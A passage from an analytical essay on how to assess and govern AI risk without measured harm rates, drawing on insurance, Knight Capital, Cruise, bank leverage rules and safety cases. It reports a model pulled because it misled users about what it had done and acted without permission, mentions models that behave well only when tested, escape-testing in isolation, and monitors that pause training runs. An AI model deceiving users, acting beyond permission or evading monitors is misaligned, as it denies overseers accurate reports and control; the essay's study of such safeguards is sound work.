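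They also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad figures. They altered three of the 12 probabilities he was due to check and wrote false justifications for them, and he objected to all three. But he was only one reviewer, and he had years of real attacks to compare the figures with. Nobody has that experience with a new kind of disaster. If amateur hackers have never attacked a uranium plant, the number of attacks without AI is zero, and multiplying zero can't give a useful estimate. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that rare, catastrophic attacks may account for much of the expected damage, and that experts find it hard to allow for them when estimating an average.

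Scenario models are more useful for harms with a clear sequence of events. They aren't meant to cover diffuse harms such as labour market disruption, for which economists at least have payroll records. Because the models give numbers, people can find out if they are wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from an attack tenfold, and the damage stays flat for years after attackers adopt AI, the model needs revising. A forecast that the damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

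### Extrapolating from a small test

Ordinary tests can detect signs of some rare failures. A chatbot might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000 and comply once. A tester who makes the request once will almost certainly see a refusal, but one who repeats it many times can estimate how often the chatbot complies. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this rate the elicitation probability and uses it to predict how a model will behave when it receives far more requests than anyone can test.

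Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a flood that happens once in a century. If *p* is a request's elicitation probability, its score is

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

A higher score means a more dangerous request. For many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of requests that score above ψ is close to a straight line once ψ is large. If 1/*n* is that share, then

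ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in a test and extend the line. Rearranging it gives the elicitation probability of the most dangerous request to expect among *n* requests:

−ln *p*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *k* = −1/*a* and *C* = e^(*b*/*a*). The table shows an invented example. The first two rows come from a test of 1,000 requests and the others extend the line.

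| Number of requests | Chance that the most dangerous one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who saw no harmful replies in the test could still expect someone among the first million users to find a request that draws a harmful reply about once in 15 attempts.

Many requests that each carry a small risk can also add up to a high risk. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

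To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and checked them against much larger ones. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of sample sizes and models, 72% were. The average error there was about fiftyfold, so some misses were very large, though most of the probabilities were tiny. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

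The forecasts assume that the requests in the test resemble those the model will receive in use. If users find a new purpose for the model, or attackers learn which wording works, the forecasts no longer apply. Banks similarly assumed before 2008 that past prices were a guide to future ones. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models receive billions of requests. The method also requires someone to specify the bad behaviour in advance, and it estimates only how often a model produces a dangerous answer. Several other things must happen before such an answer leads to someone being hurt.

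### Asking underwriters

Neither scenario models nor extrapolation can include a disaster that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues designed their underwriting proposal to address this problem. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and underwriters, whose job is to price risks, estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost. An agency combines their estimates with evidence from real events, publishes the result and commissions another story. Over many rounds, underwriters price more of the disasters that nobody had previously imagined.

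Their starting point is a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process. Total losses up to time *t* are

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*)

where *N*(*t*) is the number of disasters by then and each *Z* is the cost of one of them. If disasters happen at an average rate of λ per year, and their number and cost are independent, the expected annual loss is λ times the average cost. A disaster that costs $50 billion and happens once in 200 years on average has an expected cost of $250 million a year. There is a 90% chance of getting through any 20 years without one, so a clean record over that time says little about whether the estimate is right.

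The precedent for their proposal is an exercise that the American government runs for terrorism insurance. In 2024 it asked insurers to imagine a car bomb at a specific street corner in Atlanta scattering radioactive caesium over the city's northern districts, and it gave them the wind speed and the amount of explosive. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers, though no such attack has happened.

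This precedent supports only part of the proposal. In the exercise, insurers estimate what the attack would cost them but not how likely it is, much as banks do in stress tests. For an attack that could happen on any street, the cost is easier to estimate than the likelihood. An insurer knows which buildings it covers and what they are worth, but has no comparable list of people who might build the bomb. American insurers also don't bear the whole risk. Many stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, and Congress responded with a law under which the government shares very large losses.

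Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as told, but often makes it easier to believe. If a story has five steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 3% chance, even if every step sounds reasonable. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters who are independent of the writers, and expect them to correct this by assigning low probabilities to implausible stories. They have shown mathematically that repeated rounds of writing and underwriting can improve on estimates based only on past events. Their result assumes that underwriters can judge the stories reasonably well, which is the hardest part to check.

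### What insurers will cover

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so their policies are evidence of which risks they think they can price. In late 2025, the American insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked regulators for permission to exclude some claims involving AI from their policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies from January 2026.

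Other insurers started selling cover for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected. A policy might cover a company's losses if the share of questions its chatbot answers correctly falls from 95% to 85%. Even if the chatbot runs on a general model, the insurer can test it at one job and cap the payout.

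The exclusions and the new policies are consistent. An insurer can afford a large claim from one customer if the other customers' premiums cover it, but it can't rely on those premiums if a fault in one popular model causes thousands of customers to claim in the same week. This is the same problem as with the five mortgages, and plenty of data on ordinary claims doesn't solve it.

Insurers also refuse risks in fields where they have excellent data. Ordinary car and home policies exclude damage from war and nuclear accidents, and since 2023 Lloyd's has required its insurers to exclude the most severe state-backed attacks from standard cyber policies. An exclusion for AI therefore doesn't show that AI's harms are uniquely hard to measure. Insurers may fear many claims at once, or may want to sell the cover separately at a higher price.

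### Whether to use the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the essay on AI as "normal technology", think that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. In their view, a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model of how something works, as in poker. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, so they rely on personal judgement, and their figures often differ by a factor of ten or more.

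They also doubt that a good record on everyday questions shows any skill at judging rare disasters. Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 0.01% and a forecaster says 1%. She has overstated the risk a hundredfold, but on average her score is worse by only about 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mistake would hardly show in a contest, but a government that believed her might spend a hundred times too much.

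Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, accept much of this criticism. They write that estimates for rare or new catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear limit. They still want governments and developers to set limits before the harm occurs, with a margin of safety for the uncertainty.

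The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government still has to decide what to do about a risk it refuses to estimate. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. The safeguard is worth the money if the chance of the disaster is more than one in 1,000 each year. A regulator who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, whether or not she names a figure.

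Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that some policies are worth adopting at almost any probability of disaster. They favour measures that make society more resilient, such as better defences for computer systems, which would also stop ordinary criminals. Policymakers don't need to estimate the probability of disaster when a measure's everyday benefits justify its cost. But this argument doesn't help them judge a measure whose only purpose is to prevent the disaster, or decide how much to spend on resilience once the cheapest measures are in place.

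A broad range of estimates can still be enough to decide on a safeguard if the whole range is on one side of the break-even figure. If experts put the annual chance of the disaster anywhere between 1% and 10%, they should all support the safeguard. If their range runs from one in a million to 10%, the estimates don't settle the question. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against a single figure for human extinction, where the range is often too wide to settle it. Their argument is weaker against an estimate of how much AI might increase ransomware attacks, which have happened many times. Even there, the nine experts' answers were too far apart to support a precise rule.

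### Disasters that allow no second attempt

Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers corrected the cause. Many crashes killed everyone on board, but the investigators, the manufacturers and the other aircraft survived. Banks and regulators could learn from the 2008 financial crisis because governments kept enough of the financial system running. An AI disaster that destroyed the institutions needed to respond to it would offer no such opportunity to learn.

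A clean record is weak evidence about rare losses, and it is even weaker when the loss would leave nobody to record it. Anyone able to look back will see no such disaster, whether the technology was safe or people were lucky. Investors can compare funds that collapsed with those that survived, but researchers have no similar record of societies that didn't survive AI.

Harm can be irreversible even when it is far less severe than extinction. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't withdraw the model if it turns out to help terrorists. A company that offers the same model only through its own servers can switch it off. If the two kinds of release seem equally useful and nobody knows the risk, keeping the model on the company's servers is the better choice because the company can still correct a mistake.

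Caution can also cause irreversible losses. If someone dies waiting for a drug that AI could have helped to discover, that death is as permanent as one caused by an accident. Frazier and Thierer make the same point about delays to driverless cars. A rule that forbade any step that could conceivably cause irreversible harm would also forbid waiting. The case for extra caution is strongest when the possible disaster is much worse than the harm from delay and would also prevent people from repairing the damage.

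One practical response is to release an agent in steps small enough that a failure at any step would be survivable. A developer can give a few hundred customers a new agent with limited permissions, then expand its use if nothing goes wrong. This works for faults that show up in a small release, but it would miss a behaviour that appears once in a billion requests or a failure that requires thousands of agents to act together. By the time either appeared, the agent might already be running in hospitals and banks.

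## Which assurance practices need a measured outcome

Comparing robotaxis with human drivers requires an injury rate for each, but a developer can release an AI agent in small steps without knowing how often it will cause harm. Premise 3, that lessons from fields with measured outcomes apply only to other fields with measured outcomes, would rule out both comparison with humans and gradual release for general AI.

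### Twelve practices

The table covers twelve practices that banks, carmakers or other safety-critical industries use. The first four need a harm rate or an estimate of one.

| Practice | What people need to know | Needs a harm rate? | Closest counterpart for general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a human benchmark | How often the system and people cause harm in the same job | Yes | An agent's wrong refunds per thousand, compared with the staff's |
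| Risk-based capital | How likely each loss is, and how large | Yes | Money that a developer sets aside for harm it may cause |
| Priced insurance | The claims to expect | Yes | Policies that cover a chatbot's errors in one job |
| Numerical acceptance thresholds | Whether the rate is below a stated limit | Yes | Capability thresholds, which use test results instead |
| Independent validation | How the system should work, and whether its tests are sound | No | Outside evaluators who test a model before release |
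| Restricted operating conditions | Where engineers have good reason to trust the system | No | Agents with no internet access |
| Frozen versions and change review | What changed, and what the change could affect | No | New safety tests after further training |
| Position limits | How much the system has at stake now | No | Caps on an agent's spending, or on the number of agents |
| Automatic shutdown | Which signs suggest a fault | No | A monitor that pauses a training run |
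| Staged release | What went wrong at the last stage | No | Use in research, then by staff, then by customers |
| Incident investigation | What happened in one case, and why | No, but somebody must notice the incident | The reports on the Hugging Face attack |
| Safety cases | The hazards, the safeguards and why they should work | No, though a rate can be evidence | Safety cases for training runs |

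Position limits and automatic shutdown require measuring what the system is doing, but not the harm it causes. If a trading program holds $10 million of shares and its limit is $2 million, the firm can stop it without knowing whether the shares will rise or fall. Incident investigation needs a harmful event that somebody can trace to the system, so it helps little with harm spread thinly over millions of people.

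Independent validation depends only partly on measured outcomes. Under the 2011 American guidance, as Aldridge and Krawciw describe it, banks had to check that a model was conceptually sound and compare its predictions with results. The check for conceptual soundness can be done before any results are available.

AI developers can partly substitute capability thresholds for numerical limits on harm. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI explains that it is strengthening its safeguards partly because its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI didn't need to count attacks to apply this threshold.

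The eight practices without a rate can make a system safer, but they don't measure how safe it is. A second reviewer, for example, will catch some mistakes, but no one will know from the review how many remain. The weak reading of the argument is therefore right about the first four practices, which a regulator would most want when deciding whether a system is safe enough. The strong reading is wrong if any of the other eight works without a measured outcome.

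### Knight Capital's missing server

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

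1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature of the program, Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.
3. In July 2012 Knight began installing new code, which was supposed to replace Power Peg. The new code used the same setting that had once switched Power Peg on.
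4. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
5. When customers' orders reached that server on 1 August, the setting switched on Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending orders.

Knight received 212 customer orders and made 4 million trades, about 19,000 per order. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it would have to buy back later.

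Knight had several chances to prevent this. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the program when the account passed it, which took about a second if the positions grew at a steady rate. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg there too.

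The SEC said a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. It also criticized Knight for not retesting the old code after changing it, not connecting its limits to an automatic stop, and not telling its engineers in advance when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

None of these lessons depends on knowing how often such programs lose money. A loss rate would not have warned of the fault, because it did no harm for the seven years that Power Peg was switched off. The size of the loss gave other firms a strong reason to pay attention, but they could have learned the same lessons if an engineer had found the missed server before any money was lost.

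Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one trading group, which stopped them when their results exceeded set limits. An AI developer can't copy this for harms it can't see. But it can copy a simpler check that the SEC found Knight lacked, which is to compare the orders leaving the program with those entering it. If a user asks an agent to send one email and it sends 19,000, a program can stop the agent without working out whether the emails hurt anyone.

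### One crash and a shortened video

Cruise lost its permits in California without any regulator calculating its crash rate. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the car had not detected her underneath it.

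The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's deployment permit three weeks after the crash. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two reasons. The first is that the car tried to pull over after the crash, which suggested that Cruise's cars might not respond safely after hitting someone. The second is that Cruise showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not tell them that it moved again. The DMV learned about the second movement from another government agency.

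A single crash is almost useless for estimating a rate. The 95% Poisson interval on one event runs from 0.025 to 5.6, so the upper bound is more than 200 times the lower. But one crash can be good evidence of a fault in a fleet that shares the same software, because another car that failed to detect someone underneath it would probably also try to pull over. The California DMV accordingly told Cruise to correct the deficiencies, without setting a target for its crash rate. It also let the company keep testing with a safety driver, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

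Cruise left the dragging out of its early reports to NHTSA too. According to NHTSA's settlement with the company, Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November, a month after the crash. An analyst who relied on the earlier reports would have correctly counted one crash but missed the most important fact about it. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, as Chapman (2024) reported in *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*. It also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and set up a safety compliance programme.

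Other events may have influenced the DMV. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that the suspension followed a handful of other recent Cruise crashes and growing public opposition. The order doesn't mention these, and they didn't amount to a crash rate.

The DMV could establish that Cruise's cars had a dangerous fault without knowing their crash rate, but it needed that rate to determine whether removing them made San Francisco safer. If the cars had fewer serious crashes than human drivers overall, taking all of them off the road may have led to more injuries than it prevented.

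The closest parallel for general AI is an intrusion such as the Hugging Face attack. A regulator could require a developer to preserve its agents' messages, report the incident fully and fix the cause before continuing.

### A limit that ignores the risk estimates

Regulators can also limit risk without estimating it. A bank's leverage ratio is its capital divided by its total assets, however risky those assets are. Its risk-weighted ratio divides the same capital by a total that counts assets for less the safer they seem, using weights set by regulators or calculated with the bank's own models.

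Suppose Bank A has £4 of capital and £100 of assets that its model classifies as very safe, with an average risk weight of 20%. Bank B has £10 of capital and £100 of ordinary business loans, with a risk weight of 100%.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted ratio | 4 / 20 = 20% | 10 / 100 = 10% |
| Leverage ratio | 4 / 100 = 4% | 10 / 100 = 10% |
| Fall in asset values that uses up the capital | 4% | 10% |

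Bank A looks twice as safe by the risk-weighted ratio. That is reasonable if the model is right and Bank A's assets almost never lose 4% of their value, but Bank A is the more fragile of the two if the model is wrong.

In a 2012 speech published by the BIS, Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros compared banks' leverage ratios with their risk-weighted capital ratios. Their sample was about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. During the crisis, 37 of them failed or needed government help. Before the crisis, those 37 had leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', a difference significant at the 1% level. The risk-weighted ratios of the two groups did not differ significantly.

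Haldane and Madouros think the risk weights failed partly because they depended on too many estimates. A large bank's calculations could involve several million. A typical model of credit risk might use 20 to 30 years of data, and a model of market risk less than five. With so little history, a model can match past losses closely and still predict future ones badly.

The result doesn't hold for all banks. When Haldane and Madouros examined 8,500 American banks, most of them small, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. They suggest that risk may be easier to model at simpler banks. Another possible reason is that American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets. Yang's *Predicting bank failures* studied 417 failures from 2008 to 2012 and also found that the leverage ratio predicted failure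 better at large banks, while both ratios mattered at smaller ones.

A simple limit can distort behaviour because it treats all assets alike. *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability* (Grill, Lang and Smith) found that a minimum leverage ratio leads the banks it constrains to take slightly more risk, though the extra capital more than offsets this. The post-crisis Basel rules use both a leverage ratio and a risk-weighted capital ratio. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) compare using both to packing a coat, sunscreen and a helmet for a ski trip, since each protects against a different danger.

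An AI developer could similarly cap the number of agents that run at once, however safe each one seems in tests. The cap would limit the damage if the tests were wrong. It would also create a similar temptation, since a developer allowed only 100 agents might give each one wider permissions.

Regulators can apply a leverage limit without knowing a bank's chance of failure. But Haldane and Madouros could show that the leverage ratio was the better predictor of failure only because they knew which banks had failed. There is no comparable list of failed AI developers for comparing safety rules.

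### How a process becomes a ritual

The most serious objection to borrowing these practices is that without measured outcomes, nobody can tell whether they work. People may keep filling in forms and holding reviews because the rules require it, long after the reviews have stopped finding problems.

Knight shows how easily this happens. The SEC already required brokers to have controls on automated trading and to review them regularly. Knight's compliance staff concluded that the firm met the rule, but they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if the order program itself went wrong. Employees disagreed about whether some written procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to confirm that they existed.

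Five months before the loss, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate. It should have stated that the firm's controls complied with the rule, but because of a drafting mistake he didn't notice, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Eight senior employees had signed a report to him with a similar mistake.

Safety cases can also become a "paper-based bureaucratic exercise", a danger that Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, although they recommend safety cases for AI. Their example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Habli and colleagues also accept that little robust evidence shows that safety cases work as a form of regulation. Industries have adopted them mainly because the idea seems sensible.

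However, measured outcomes don't reliably prevent ritual. The official review of the Nimrod accident found that people working on the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. The good record made them less careful. Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could send bad orders.

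The objection still has merit, because in finance or aviation a disaster eventually exposes an ineffective process. Knight's reviews looked adequate until its disaster in August 2012 showed that they weren't. A chatbot developer's reviews could fail to prevent a slow rise in loneliness and still look adequate for decades.

### Testing the process before the disaster

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power can't wait until a disaster to find out which safeguards work, so they test the safeguards directly. For example, nuclear operators regularly test their emergency shutdown systems. These tests produce a measured outcome for the safeguard itself and don't require a meltdown.

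An AI developer could likewise raise a false alarm without warning and time how long its staff take to stop a thousand agents. At Knight Capital, each minute of delay cost about $10 million on average. The developer could also insert deliberate faults into software updates to see whether reviewers find them. If they find 45 of 50, they catch about 90% of such faults, with a 95% confidence interval from 78% to 97%. If they find only five, the review gives little protection against such faults, and the developer has learned this without harming anyone.

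These tests work best for faults that people can imagine. Reviewers who catch every planted coding error may still miss a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested.

Aviation engineers also use checks that apply before anything goes wrong, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe three. Engineers must show that the design meets the safety requirements, that the finished system matches the design, and that any part the requirements didn't call for, such as unused code, can do no unacceptable harm. If Knight had applied the last check, someone would have had to explain why Power Peg was still on the servers and show that it could do no unacceptable harm.

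British nuclear regulators adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. Habli and colleagues explain that the regulator sets goals and the operator must argue that its plant meets them. A good regulator then looks for weaknesses in the argument. Reviewers can therefore reject a safety case even when no accident has happened, whereas a checklist can be complete and still omit the main danger.

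### When nobody can state the operating conditions

This reply from aviation and nuclear power depends on engineers knowing what the system is for. A British defence standard quoted by Habli and colleagues requires a safety case to be "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". A robotaxi company can state an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather the car is designed for, but there is no equivalent for a chatbot that answers questions from anyone about anything.

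Habli and colleagues find that most safety cases for frontier models concern dangerous abilities, such as help with making weapons, without considering a particular setting. They want developers to connect these safety cases to ones for the products that use the models. A hospital that uses a general model to summarise patients' notes can state which patients and documents are involved and which doctor checks the summary. It can then ask what would happen if the model left out an allergy.

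Developers can also restrict what a model is able to do, even if they can't predict what people will ask it. An agent with no internet access can't attack another company's servers, whatever its instructions. This kind of limit helps prevent intrusions but not bad advice, because the advice reaches the user as ordinary text.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose surrounding AI with simpler components, or guards, that engineers can fully understand. A guard on a trading program can be as simple as a position limit. A guard on a driverless car has to recognise pedestrians, which itself requires machine learning, and a guard on a chatbot would have to recognise bad medical advice.

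Frequent changes cause another problem, because freezing a version and reviewing each change works only if someone controls the changes. When a trading agent depends on another company's model, as in Aldridge and Krawciw's example, the supplier's update can change a fund's strategy without setting off any alarm. The fund could ask for a fixed version or repeat its tests after each update, and it wouldn't need a measured harm rate to do either.

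### What developers and lawmakers have adopted

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) relies mostly on practices from the lower part of the table. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow it test their models and describe how a model could lead to serious harm. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that they can also estimate risks in words. This option makes the code usable where nobody has a harm rate. It also makes it easier for risk assessment to become a ritual, because it's hard to prove that a risk described as "moderate" was really high.

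OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company intends to comply with the European act and a Californian law on frontier AI. It includes a form of change review. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, and must revise a report if further training changes what a model can do. Blockport adds that independent evaluators test OpenAI's safeguards, which is the closest equivalent to an outside audit. However, a company that chooses its own evaluators has more control over their findings than a bank has over its supervisor's.

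After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI went further. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

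The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines include monitors that automatically pause a run when an agent misbehaves, and records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. Knight had no such automatic stop, and unalterable records would make it harder for a company to leave things out of a report, as Cruise did. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of finished models.

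OpenAI also did not wait for a measured harm rate before deciding not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems says the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was more often dishonest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's chief executive said the model would not have been good for users. The decision may have been easier because OpenAI had an earlier model to sell.

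By November 2026 OpenAI had made staged release a formal process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, in which researchers test a model in isolation, then employees use it for practical work, and finally customers get access. A model needs a safety review before each move to the next stage. During training it has no live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated system. These attempts test a safeguard directly, much as a shutdown drill does in a nuclear plant, and can help OpenAI find a weak safeguard before a real escape.

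Nearly all of this is OpenAI's own account of rules it wrote, applies and can change. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, has called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says the company will support state laws until Congress acts.

Finance has been slow to apply such practices to its own AI agents, even though it can measure their profits every day. In an informal online poll by Aldridge and Krawciw, 88% of the finance professionals who responded said their firm had no working system for governing AI agents. Anyone could choose to answer, so the figure is only a rough guide. Public filings are better evidence. Of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI, only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it.
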